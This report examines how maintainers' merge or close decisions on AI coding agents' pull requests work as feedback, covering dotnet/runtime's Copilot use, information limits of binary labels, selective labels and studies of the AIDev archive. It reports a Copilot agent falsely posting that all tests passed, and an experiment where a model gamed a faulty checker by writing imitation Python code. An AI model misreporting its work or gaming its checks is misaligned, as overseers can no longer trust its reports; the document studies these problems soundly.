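# Human Review of AI-Written Pull Requests as Feedback: What Rejections Cost and What They Teach

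## How an AI-written change is reviewed, and what a closed pull request records

A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a shared codebase that waits for review until someone merges it into the code or closes it. That decision usually falls to a maintainer, who has the right to make it for the project. For most of their history, PRs came from programmers or from simple bots that updated version numbers. Since 2025, they have also come from AI coding agents, which are programs built around a language model. An agent takes a task in plain words, edits the files, runs the tests and submits the result as a PR. An agent PR is one whose code came mainly from an agent, regardless of who requested it.

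In some companies agents already write most of the code. Anthropic stated in the October 2026 filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The filing doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, as Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, published by Infobae. An earlier figure is better defined. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. On the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an agent lands 65% of the product engineering PRs, the programmer Simon Willison reports. People there still review critical changes by hand, though the team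 increasingly relies on automated review. Older projects have moved less far. In dotnet/runtime, the core code of Microsoft's .NET programming platform, Microsoft counted 878 PRs from its main agent among 6,181 between May 2025 and March 2026, or 14%.

Each review ends in acceptance or rejection, and these decisions become data. Companies can train models on them, teams can use them to revise the instructions they give their agents, and researchers use them to judge how well an agent performs. Unlike a merged pull request, a closed one adds no code to the project and leaves only a record, which raises the question of when it is worth the reviewer's time.

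### From task to decision

In October 2025, Stephen Toub, an engineer on the .NET team, was reading old dotnet/runtime bug reports on a phone and assigned more than 20 of them to GitHub's Copilot coding agent in about an hour. One led to PR 120638, which Microsoft describes in its account of the project's first ten months with the agent. The PR was closed even though the agent did what it was asked to do.

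The task was a GitHub issue, a numbered bug report or request, proposing that .NET reject regular expressions such as `^*`, which it accepted at the time. Regular expressions are patterns that programs use to search text. In them, `^` stands for the start of the text and `*` means "repeat", so `^*` means a repeated start, which makes little sense.

When someone assigns an issue to Copilot, the agent plans the work, opens a PR, writes the code, runs the tests and then asks for review, according to GitHub's introduction to the tool. It works in its own development environment and pushes its edits as commits (saved bundles of changes) to a draft PR. The person who assigned the task can follow its progress in the session logs, according to GitHub's launch announcement. In PR 120638, Copilot found the right places in the parser, made small, clean edits, and changed the existing tests that expected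 the old behaviour.

Continuous integration (CI) then runs automatic builds and tests on each PR. GitHub normally starts a suite of checks whenever a new commit arrives, and each check ends in a result such as success, failure, skipped or timed out. On Copilot's PRs, however, the checks wait until a person approves the run, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. Developers don't always wait for every check to pass before merging, though engineers generally hold that they should. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) reports that, among merged PRs from four agents, the most active developers in a project had merged 11.2% of theirs without running any checks, compared with 19.1% for less active developers.

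A human reviewer then reads the change and can comment on single lines, request a different approach, or mention Copilot by name in a comment, which sets the agent to work again. Copilot acts only on comments from people with write permission. The exchange may take several rounds. In one case from Cynthia and colleagues, a developer asked Copilot to migrate a set of interface tests, and the first commit failed CI. When the developer pointed this out, Copilot pushed a second commit and posted that all tests were now passing, which was false. After further rounds, the developer accepted the PR with two integration checks still failing.

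The developer who asked Copilot for a PR cannot also approve it, so in projects that require approval, merging the PR takes at least two people, while closing it takes only one. Approval and merging are separate steps, however, and the person who merges the PR is usually the one who launched the agent. This was the case for 6,337 of the 6,819 merged agent PRs that Cynthia and colleagues collected.

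Toub read the changed tests in PR 120638 and saw that .NET accepted the odd patterns on purpose, and that the old tests had documented those design decisions. Toub closed both the PR and the issue, and estimated that Copilot had saved several hours of investigation.

### What "closed" records

GitHub lists PR 120638 as closed without merge, meaning that its code was not added to the project. An outcome label records only whether a PR was merged or closed, and is used as data about the agent's work. Researchers often treat closure without merge as rejection. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) count every PR closed without merge as rejected, following earlier work. A rejection ordinarily means that a person decided against a change, but many PRs are closed without any such decision.

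Some closed pull requests (PRs) record a rejection. In one PR that Nakashima and colleagues read, the project's owner criticised changes that Claude Code had generated, closed the PR and labelled it SLOP, a common insult for low-value AI output. But authors also close their own PRs. One apologised for the size of a change and promised to resubmit it as several smaller ones. Another wrote "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this" and had never intended a merge.

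Devin, another coding agent, can close its own inactive PRs, and one such PR ends with its comment "Closing due to inactivity for more than 7 days." Inactivity accounted for 32.1% of the 109 closed Devin PRs in the sample of Nakashima and colleagues, and for none of the Copilot ones. A comparison of the two agents' closed PRs would therefore reflect a setting in Devin's software as well as any difference in the code.

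Many repositories use a timer to close inactive PRs. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a bot closed a PR after the contributor never answered a reviewer's comment. Timers matter a good deal in dotnet/runtime, where drafts expire after 30 days without activity. Microsoft had a language model sort the 253 closed Copilot PRs by cause, and it classified 112 of them (44%) as expired or abandoned drafts. The sorting is approximate, but the sizes of the PRs are consistent with it. Of the closed PRs, 56 had no changed lines, typically because a developer had dropped the task before the agent began coding or because the issue needed no further fix.

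Pull requests also go unmerged for reasons other than a reviewer's objection to the code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 closures to the companies that run the agents, because the agent became unreachable, failed partway or hit a request limit. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) lists some rarer causes, including login problems, the archiving of a whole repository, and submitters who closed a PR to replace it with a cleaner one.

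Agent PRs are often closed for reasons other than bad code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 closed agent PRs from popular projects, with two people classifying each one. They found a visible technical failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work, in 126 of them (35.7%). Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons, for instance because a different PR had already done the job. The other 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason on the page. Some of these may well have been technical failures too, so the true share of failed code in the sample is between 36% and 69%.

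In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 228 of 600 closed agent pull requests (38%) had received no meaningful response from a human reviewer. These closures took little of reviewers' attention and record no human judgement of the code.

The label "merged" has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it doesn't distinguish PRs that were changed during review from those merged unchanged. Among 364 merged PRs, Peralta and colleagues found 28 that the agent had revised after a reviewer's feedback and another 28 to which reviewers had added their own commits.

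### Requested and unsolicited agent PRs

The meaning of a closure also depends on who asked for the change. Every Copilot PR in dotnet/runtime began with an explicit request from someone with maintainer rights. That person knew the task, could judge the result and had chosen to spend time on it. If the attempt failed, the same team could change what it asked for next time.

An unsolicited agent PR comes from an outsider who used an agent to write a change the maintainers did not ask for. This person may not understand the code. Any lesson from closing the PR has to reach someone the maintainers do not know, and it may reach nobody.

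The closest large body of evidence on this second setting is *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, for which Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for PRs whose title or label marked them as AI slop. They found 1,786 across 76 projects, with about 42% coming from just two projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then levelled off. Among the PRs for which GitHub shows who closed them, maintainers closed 90.0%, bots 5.9% and the people who opened them 4.1%. Half of the closures came within about six hours. In dotnet/runtime, by contrast, unmerged Copilot PRs most often lapsed or were dropped.

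The merge rates differ even more. A merge rate is the share of PRs that end in a merge, counted over either all PRs or only the decided ones. In dotnet/runtime, 535 of Copilot's PRs were merged, 253 were closed and 90 were still open, so its merge rate was 67.9% of decided PRs or 60.9% of all PRs. Of the PRs that Raskin and colleagues collected, 0.6% were merged. Those PRs were collected because somebody had already condemned them, while the .NET engineers had increasingly picked tasks they expected the agent to manage. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much better agents do when insiders launch them, and neither figure is a merge rate for agent PRs in general.

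An older finding also supports keeping the settings apart. In a 2014 study of 659,501 PRs, cited in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Tsay and colleagues found that an author's earlier dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. An insider's agent may therefore benefit from the insider's standing. Yet the archives tend to hold PRs from both settings together, including AIDev, the public dataset of some 930,000 agent PRs that many of the studies use.

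The split between "core" and "peripheral" developers in some of this research does not solve the problem. Cynthia and colleagues rank people by their share of a project's PR activity and call the top fifth core. Members of the peripheral group merged 5,319 agent PRs that they had requested themselves, so the group includes people with merge rights, not just outsiders.

### Training signals and steering signals

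A closed pull request can affect an agent's later work as a training signal, which changes the model's weights, or as a steering signal, which changes the agent's instructions, memory, tools or tasks without changing the weights. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds.

Training on outcomes usually means reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

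Suppose a company gathers 10,000 of its agent's PRs, gives each merge a reward of 1 and each closure a reward of 0, and trains the model on the result. This takes little work because nobody has to explain the decisions. But PR 120638 would get a 0 even though it made clean edits in the right places, and so would a sound fix that expired unread after 30 days.

The maintainers of dotnet/runtime steered Copilot without changing its weights. In its early months there, Copilot kept using a .NET declaration called `InternalsVisibleTo`, which opens the private parts of a library to outside code, so that it could test them. The maintainers avoid this declaration because each use makes the library harder to change later. They added a note to the instruction file that Copilot reads before it starts work, so the note applied to the next task. Microsoft reports that Copilot then used the declaration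 much less often.

Whoever wrote that note had to know what was wrong with the earlier changes. A single PR closed without explanation gives a team nothing to add to the file, but the team can still sort a few hundred of them by kind of task to learn which work to keep away from the agent.

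## How much a yes-or-no decision can tell in theory

Information theory measures how much someone learns from a message by how unexpected it was. This gives an upper limit on what anyone can learn from knowing only that a PR was merged or closed.

### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit. Each halving of the probability adds another bit, so an event with a 1 in 8 chance has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a certain event has none.

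In dotnet/runtime, 67.9% of Copilot's decided PRs were merged, so a merge has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.679, or about 0.56 bits, and a closure has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.321, or about 1.64 bits. Someone who already knows the merge rate therefore learns almost three times as much from a closure as from a merge. The average surprisal, called entropy, weights each figure by how often it occurs. Here it is 0.679 × 0.56 + 0.321 × 1.64, or about 0.91 bits per decision.

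Closures carry more information than merges in this project only because they are rarer. The reverse is true of the slop PRs that Raskin and colleagues collected, of which maintainers merged only 0.6%. A closure in that group has a surprisal of less than 0.01 bits, a merge has about 7.4, and the average decision has about 0.05. This average, the entropy, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when merges and closures are equally common.

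The same limit appears in training. A common reinforcement learning method has the model attempt one task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, notes that if every attempt gets the same reward, the training procedure has no direction in which to adjust the weights.

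### What the label reveals about the agent's work

The 0.91 bits measure how unpredictable the label is, and only some of that unpredictability comes from the quality of the agent's work. If a maintainer decided by tossing a fair coin, each decision would have a full bit of entropy, but nobody would learn anything about the code from it.

Mutual information measures how much the outcome label reduces uncertainty about whether the agent's work fell short. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) writes it as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Here X is whether the work fell short, Y is the label, H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information cannot exceed the label's entropy, so 0.91 bits is an upper limit.

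The manual classification by Peralta and colleagues has the figures needed for an illustration. People closed 37% of the 9,799 agent PRs in their data. In the sample they read, the agent had visibly failed in 35.7% of closures, another 33.1% were unexplained, and 15.4% of merges had needed a reviewer's feedback or commits. Suppose that an agent's work "fell short" if it failed visibly or needed this kind of help. Scaled to 1,000 PRs, the figures are:

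| | Closed | Merged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell short, if no unexplained closure was the agent's fault | 132 | 97 | 229 |
| Fell short, if every unexplained closure was the agent's fault | 254 | 97 | 351 |
| All PRs | 369 | 631 | 1,000 |

If none of the unexplained closures was the agent's fault, a PR has a 22.9% chance of having fallen short, which amounts to 0.776 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the PR was merged lowers the chance to 15.4% and the uncertainty to 0.62 bits. Learning that it was closed raises the chance to 35.7%, which is closer to 50%, so the uncertainty rises to 0.94 bits. The weighted average of the two uncertainties is 0.738 bits, about 0.04 bits less than before the decision was known. This reduction is the mutual information between the decision and whether the PR fell short.

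If all of the unexplained closures were the agent's fault, the uncertainty would start at 0.935 bits and fall to an average of 0.722 once the label is known, so the label would provide about 0.21 bits. The label's entropy in these data is 0.95 bits, so between 4% and 22% of it concerns the agent's work. The rest reflects things like duplicates, abandoned tasks and project habits.

These figures assume that the sample represents all 9,799 PRs, that the people who classified it were right about the causes they could see, and that the 5.5% of merges with unclear histories were sound. The definition of "fell short" matters most. It counts a PR against the agent even if the agent fixed it after one round of feedback, which many teams would consider ordinary work. If the only merges counted as falling short are those to which reviewers added their own commits, 7.7% of the total, the range rises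 to between 0.09 and 0.31 bits. The calculation illustrates scale, and another project would have different numbers.

### Cost per bit

According to Microsoft's account of dotnet/runtime, careful review of a complex agent PR takes 30 to 60 minutes. At 0.21 bits per decision, a 30-minute review takes about 2.4 hours per bit of information about the agent's work. At 0.04 bits, a 60-minute review takes 25 hours per bit. Microsoft also describes a five-minute review of a one-line fix to a regular expression bug, which at 0.21 bits would take 24 minutes per bit.

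This calculation combines review times from one project with information figures from others. It also counts all the review time as spent on getting the label, although maintainers review code mainly to keep faults out of the project and would do so even if nobody used the result as feedback. The calculation therefore best fits an unsolicited PR that the project never wanted, because the maintainer gets little besides the label from reviewing it.

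A written reason can add a lot of information for little extra time. If a closure has ten equally likely causes, naming the right one provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The word "closed" provides none of these bits, because all ten causes lead to closure. If the reviewer knows the cause after 30 minutes of reading and needs one more minute to type it, the whole review takes about 9 minutes per bit.

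The 3.3 bits refer to a bigger question than the 0.04 to 0.21 bits do. Whether the work fell short is a yes-or-no question with at most 1 bit to learn, while the cause of a closure has ten possible answers and is closer to what a team needs to know when it rewrites an agent's instructions. The figure of 3.3 bits is also a maximum. If one cause accounted for 55% of closures and the other nine for 5% each, a correct reason would provide 2.4 bits on average, and a careless or wrong one would provide less. Measuring how much agents gain in practice from written feedback takes experiments.

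### One label for a long task

A coding task involves many choices, such as which file to edit, which approach to take and what to test. Working out which choices led to the result is called the credit assignment problem, and a single label at the end helps very little with it.

In PR 120633 in dotnet/runtime, Stephen Toub asked Copilot to use a Windows encryption library for one of .NET's internal functions. Copilot's first version was full of tangled conditional code. After several rounds of feedback, it split the code into separate files for each platform. The change also made some compiled programs larger. The PR was closed after more than 20 commits, and the "closed" label doesn't distinguish the tangled first version from the improved one. Toub concluded that Copilot struggles with architectural choices, but he learned this by following the work through its revisions.

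Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They trained a critic, a model that predicts whether an agent's work succeeded from a record of that work. They divided conversations with a coding agent into segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's statement that it has finished. Segments averaged 38,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. When several segments contribute to a PR, they all receive its label, even if a later segment overwrote an earlier one's code.

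*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) sets out a mathematical version of the problem. A learner takes a fixed number of steps and then receives a single reward of 0 or 1. Each step contributes to a hidden total, and a higher total makes a reward of 1 more likely. The learner never sees the contributions and has to infer them by comparing many attempts.

Learning how much each choice contributes is far easier if the contributions add up. Twenty yes-or-no choices allow more than a million combinations, but if each choice only adds to or subtracts from the total, the learner has about 20 quantities to estimate. This assumption often fails in programming, because whether one choice is right can depend on the others. For example, a test that suits a fix in one file may be useless if the agent made the fix in another.

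*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that an entire attempt in reinforcement learning supplies about one bit of information. In supervised training, where a model learns to reproduce example text, every token supplies some information. A reinforcement learning run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each would therefore absorb at most 320,000 bits. The company tested the idea by training only a small set of weights added to the model. Even training the smallest set, with about 3 million weights, did as well on mathematics problems as training all of the model's weights.

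By comparison, 9,799 PRs at 0.04 to 0.21 bits each supply roughly 400 to 2,000 bits about which of them fell short.

### Labels that are missing for a reason

Some PRs have no outcome yet, and many closed ones have no stated reason. Whether an analyst can safely leave these PRs out depends on why the information is missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) set out the conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to be missing, and statisticians still use the resulting classification.

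In the simplest case, every item has the same chance of being missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, on stefvanbuuren.name, defines such data as "missing completely at random". Data are "missing at random", a weaker condition, if the chance depends only on things the analyst has recorded. For example, reviewers might be less likely to explain why they closed a PR when it is large, and an analyst could correct for this by comparing PRs of the same size. Data are "missing not at random" if the chance depends on the missing value itself, and the analyst then cannot correct for it from the records alone.

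Suppose agents' failures caused 500 of 1,000 closures. Reviewers explain 80% of the other 500, because "duplicate of another PR" is quick to write, but only 40% of the agents' failures, because explaining bad code takes effort. The record then has 400 explained closures with other causes and 200 explained failures. An analyst who drops the unexplained closures will conclude that agents caused a third of closures, when the true share is half. Collecting ten times as many PRs would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate at a third.

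Peralta and colleagues suggest treating unexplained closures separately or leaving them out of some evaluations. Excluding these closures from the paper's sample would put the agents' share of closures at 53%, and the label would then provide about 0.12 bits instead of 0.04 or 0.21. But this is only right if the unexplained closures resemble the explained ones, which nothing in the record can confirm.

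Finer measures have the same problem. Wang and colleagues also label segments by code survival, the share of an agent's lines that remain in the final merged change. A segment gets no survival label if no commits can be traced to it, which can happen because the agent failed to produce usable code. Only 4% of their segments have a survival label, and 6% have a merge label.

### Changes that nobody merged

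A merged change can later prove to be a mistake. In dotnet/runtime, the team reverted 3 of Copilot's 535 merged PRs. The 253 closed PRs had no such check because nobody ran their code in the product, so the project has no way to count how many, if any, were closed by mistake.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) by Lakkaraju and colleagues. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wanted to know whether an AI system could improve on its loan officers. The lender could tell from repayment records who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the system would have refused, but not when they had refused one that the system would have approved, because there was no loan to repay.

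If a critic agreed with the .NET reviewers on every merge but would also have merged 80 of the 253 closed PRs, between 0 and 80 of those might have caused trouble, and the project's history cannot narrow the range. The size of this uncertainty depends on how often the critic would accept PRs that people rejected, as D'Amour shows, and it doesn't shrink as a project makes more decisions of the same kind.

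One common response is to learn only from the accepted cases, for example by training an agent on merged PRs alone. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this the naive solution. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections that reweight the accepted cases to resemble the whole population often fail too, even if the record contains everything the decision-makers knew. For instance, if maintainers close every PR that adds a new public function, there are no merged examples of such PRs to give more weight to.

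The record also rarely contains everything the reviewer knew. A maintainer may close a PR because of a plan discussed in a meeting. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of answers when decision-makers have such private knowledge. It can give an exact answer only if the outcomes are missing at random given the record and every kind of case has some chance of acceptance.

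Differences between reviewers can help. If a strict and a lenient maintainer receive similar PRs, the lenient one merges some that the strict one would have closed, and the later history of those merged PRs shows whether strictness was worthwhile. *The Selective Labels Problem* builds its method on such differences, and D'Amour describes newer work that gets tighter limits by combining two groups of decisions from a randomised trial. Open-source projects seldom meet the conditions for these methods because maintainers tend to review the code they know best. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead use cases where experts decide consistently. For PRs, that could mean treating a closure as a reliable verdict if nearly all experienced reviewers would have closed the change, though this would still leave out the disputed cases.

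### When errors average out

The small amount of information in each decision may matter less than it seems. Reinforcement learning works well with very little information per attempt, sometimes producing large gains in as few as ten training steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests that this is because those few bits are about exactly what the trainer wants. Supervised training supplies far more bits, but most concern the wording of the examples and have little to do with success at the task.

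The essay assumes a perfectly specified reward, as acknowledged in a footnote. A merge label is far from perfectly specified, because most of its information is about things other than what the reward is meant to measure. Errors in the labels can still average out over many PRs, depending on what causes them.

Suppose a team compares two ways of instructing its agent. Approach A produces sound changes 80% of the time and approach B 60%. A perfect reviewer would merge exactly the sound ones. The table shows how two kinds of reviewer error change the merge rates.

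| | Approach A | Approach B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound changes | 80% | 60% | +20 points |
| Merge rate if 30% of all labels are flipped at random | 62% | 54% | +8 points |
| Merge rate if a timer closes 35% of A's sound changes unread | 52% | 60% | −8 points |

With random errors, A still comes out ahead, though by less. With 50 PRs for each approach, chance would typically shift the difference by about 10 points, which could easily hide A's lead. With 5,000 for each, the shift would be about 1 point, and the team would see that A is better.

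The timer's errors, unlike random ones, can favor one approach. For example, approach A might lead to longer PRs that wait longer for a reader. Only 14% of the labels are then wrong, less than half as many as in the random case, yet B appears better. With 5,000 PRs for each approach, the team would be almost certain of the wrong answer.

According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors multiply the learning signal by J, which is 1 minus the rate of wrongful acceptance minus the rate of wrongful rejection. In the example, J is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the 20-point difference shrinks to 8 points. If the errors in the merge label were random, J would be between 0.27 and 0.55, based on the figures from Peralta and colleagues. A team would then need roughly three to fourteen times as many PRs to detect a given difference as it would with perfect labels.

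Training experiments mostly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. With 50% reversed, where J is zero, it learned nothing. But tolerance varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

Systematic errors depend on some property of the work, so a model can learn to seek or avoid that property. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately put faults in the program that checked the answers. In one run, the checker rejected correct answers that used a certain mathematical notation. The model stopped using the notation, then learned to do the sums almost as well as usual. In another, the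 checker approved any answer containing the word "python". The model began writing imitation Python code followed by an invented result, and ended up getting 0.6% of the sums right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker.

Wrongful closures are therefore likely to do less harm in training than wrongful merges. An agent whose sound work is sometimes closed learns more slowly or picks up a harmless habit, but one that gets faulty work merged by making it look tidy has a reason to do it again. Gupta and Joshi report that even when errors are random, wrongful acceptance does more harm than wrongful rejection at the same value of J. But the experiments they survey used short problems with automatic checkers, and none trained an agent on long tasks like the ones behind a PR.

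Real merge labels contain systematic errors. In the data of Peralta and colleagues, people merged 71.0% of the PRs from OpenAI's Codex and 53.6% of those from Devin. With several thousand PRs from each agent, chance cannot explain this difference of 17.4 points. Multiplying each agent's closure rate by each cause's share of the sampled closures attributes 16 of those points to closures for workflow reasons, which made up about 21% of all Devin PRs and 5% of Codex PRs. Closures with a visible technical failure were slightly more common for Codex, at about 14% of its PRs compared with 11% for Devin.

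That doesn't make Codex the weaker agent. Reviewers helped with 23% of Devin's merged PRs in the sample and fewer than 1% of Codex's, a gap that may reflect stricter projects as much as worse code. A company that rewarded both agents by merge rate would still mostly be rewarding the difference in workflow, and more PRs from the same projects would only measure that difference more precisely.

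## What public archives show about why agent pull requests fail

Most published figures on failed agent PRs, including those in the calculations above, come from the AIDev archive. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, built it by searching GitHub for public PRs from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Most later studies use the larger version described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 PRs from 116,211 repositories.

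GitHub has no field that shows whether an agent wrote a change, so the researchers searched for traces that agents leave. Devin opens PRs from its own account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor work on branches (separate lines of work on the code) whose names begin with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", and for Copilot the researchers also checked the account name. Claude Code adds a line of text that names Claude as co-author. If someone renames the branch or deletes that line, the PR is missing from the archive. A branch name also shows only that somebody used Codex, not how much of the code it wrote.

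The full archive has little beyond titles, descriptions, dates and outcomes. It includes comments, reviews, commits and event histories for only 33,596 PRs, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like). Nearly every study of why agent PRs fail therefore uses this 3.6% of the archive.

AIDev records the agents of early to mid 2025. It ends on 1 August 2025 and covers only the first eleven weeks of Codex PRs. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* that Devin's merge rate was already rising in that period, by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from about 60% to 80%, while Devin was taking on more new features. In repositories that use agents, the share of agent PRs merged without any review has since fallen, from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% by February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on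 Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

### Which pull requests people merge

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, by Ehsani and colleagues, compared merged and unmerged PRs across the whole subset. People had merged 71.5% of them, with rates ranging from 43.0% for Copilot to 82.6% for Codex. The overall figure mostly reflects Codex, which produced 65% of the PRs. The other four agents together had a merge rate of 51%.

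The kind of task mattered too. People merged 84% of documentation PRs and 79% of changes to CI settings, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Differences in tasks don't explain the gap between agents, because Codex's performance PRs were merged more often (68%) than Copilot's documentation PRs (61%). *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) lists how many PRs of each kind every agent opened. If Copilot had worked on Codex's mix of tasks but kept its own merge rate for each kind, its overall rate, roughly estimated from these counts, would still have been about 43%.

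Failed CI checks were the clearest sign that a PR might not be merged. In a statistical model that also included the size of the change and the amount of review, each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. The odds are the chance of a merge divided by the chance of no merge, so a PR with the average 71.5% chance of merging has odds of 2.5 to 1. With one failed check, its chance would be about 68%, and with five, about 53%.

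Some of this association may arise because developers lose interest in PRs before fixing the failing checks. Ehsani and colleagues took the CI result from the last commit in each PR, so these abandoned PRs have both a failed result and no merge.

Unmerged PRs also tended to be slightly larger and to have more failed checks. In random pairs of one merged and one unmerged PR, the unmerged PR would have more changed lines 17 percentage points more often than the merged one, and more failed checks 24 points more often.

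### How the denominator changes the result

Ehsani and colleagues calculated the merge rate by dividing merged PRs by all PRs, including those still open. Nakashima and colleagues left out the open ones. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed or merged PRs from repositories with certain open-source licences, and only if someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on them. The merge rates below all come from the same subset of AIDev.

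| Agent | All PRs | Decided PRs only | Decided PRs with an outside review or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |

Leaving out open PRs raises Copilot's rate by 12 points and Devin's by less than 2, because 22% of Copilot's PRs were still open, compared with only 3% of Devin's. Copilot therefore trails Devin by 11 points in the first column, matches it in the second and leads it in the third. The gap between Codex and Copilot shrinks from 40 points to 10.

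The last column covers only PRs that received comments. This excludes about 90% of Codex's decided PRs but fewer than half of Copilot's, so the column describes a very different group of PRs for each agent. Pinna and colleagues concluded from these PRs that the type of task matters more than the choice of agent. On the full subset, the agents differ by 40 points and the main types of task by 29, which suggests that the choice of agent matters more.

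No column gives the true success rate. Counting open PRs as failures is too harsh because they might still succeed. Leaving them out assumes they will turn out like the decided ones. Copilot's rate would reach 65% if people eventually merged all of its open PRs, so the record as it stood is consistent with any rate from 43% to 65%.

The agents also open their PRs at different stages of the work. In *Tracking Copilot vs. Codex vs. Cursor vs. Devin PR Performance*, lukehoban pointed out that Codex users can revise or abandon a change in private and open a PR only when they want to share it, while other products open a draft as soon as the task begins. A Codex attempt abandoned in private is therefore not counted, while an abandoned Copilot attempt counts as a closure. lukehoban has an interest in this argument, since he works on coding agents at GitHub, whose product ranks last in the first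 column. But it fits the record of dotnet/runtime, where some closed Copilot PRs contained no code changes.

A later sample gives a different ranking again. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers decided PRs from popular Python projects up to 20 November 2025. Its counts give merge rates of 90% for Codex, 69% for Copilot and 38% for Devin. Codex leads every ranking, but the order of the others depends on the projects, the dates and the counting rule.

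The same problem affects two studies of bug fixes. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh report in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* that developers rejected 46.4% of agents' fixes. Alam, Mondal and Roy report in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* that 26.1% of 8,106 fixes closed without a merge. The studies agree on the facts, and the 1,497 closures behind the higher rate are also counted in the lower one. But Abujadallah and colleagues left out 543 open PRs and all 4,338 Codex fixes. They argued that a "codex" label doesn't show what the agent contributed. Only 14.2% of the Codex fixes had closed unmerged, so leaving them out raised the rejection rate.

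### Reading the closed pull requests

Several teams read samples of failed PRs by hand to find out why they failed. Ehsani and colleagues drew 600 from the five agents, though 38 had disappeared from GitHub before the analysis. The largest group, 228 PRs, had received no meaningful human response. The next largest were 142 that duplicated other work and 99 that failed CI or tests. Maintainers called the change unwanted in 24 cases. Incorrect code accounted for 19 closures and incomplete code for 15. In nine, the agent repeatedly misunderstood or ignored a reviewer's requests.

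Alam and colleagues identified 12 reasons why 326 bug fixes were closed. The most common was that another PR had already solved the problem (72 closures), followed by failed tests (59) and wrong or incomplete fixes (50). Build failures caused only 7 closures. The agents' code usually compiled, but it often didn't do what the project needed.

Abujadallah and colleagues read 306 closed fixes and found 14 reasons for closure, but could not assign any of them to 151 of the PRs. Among the rest, the most common reason was inactivity (53), followed by failures of the agent itself (23), failed CI (21), replacement by other work (18) and incorrect fixes (17). Reviewers had put some effort into these PRs, with a median of between 1 and 4.5 comments for each group of reasons, compared with 2 for merged fixes.

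The two people who first labelled these 306 PRs disagreed about 93 of them, and a third person settled those cases. Some disagreement is unavoidable when a PR has several problems. If a reviewer points out a bug, the agent fails to fix it, and a timer closes the PR a month later, a labeller could reasonably choose either the bug or inactivity as the cause.

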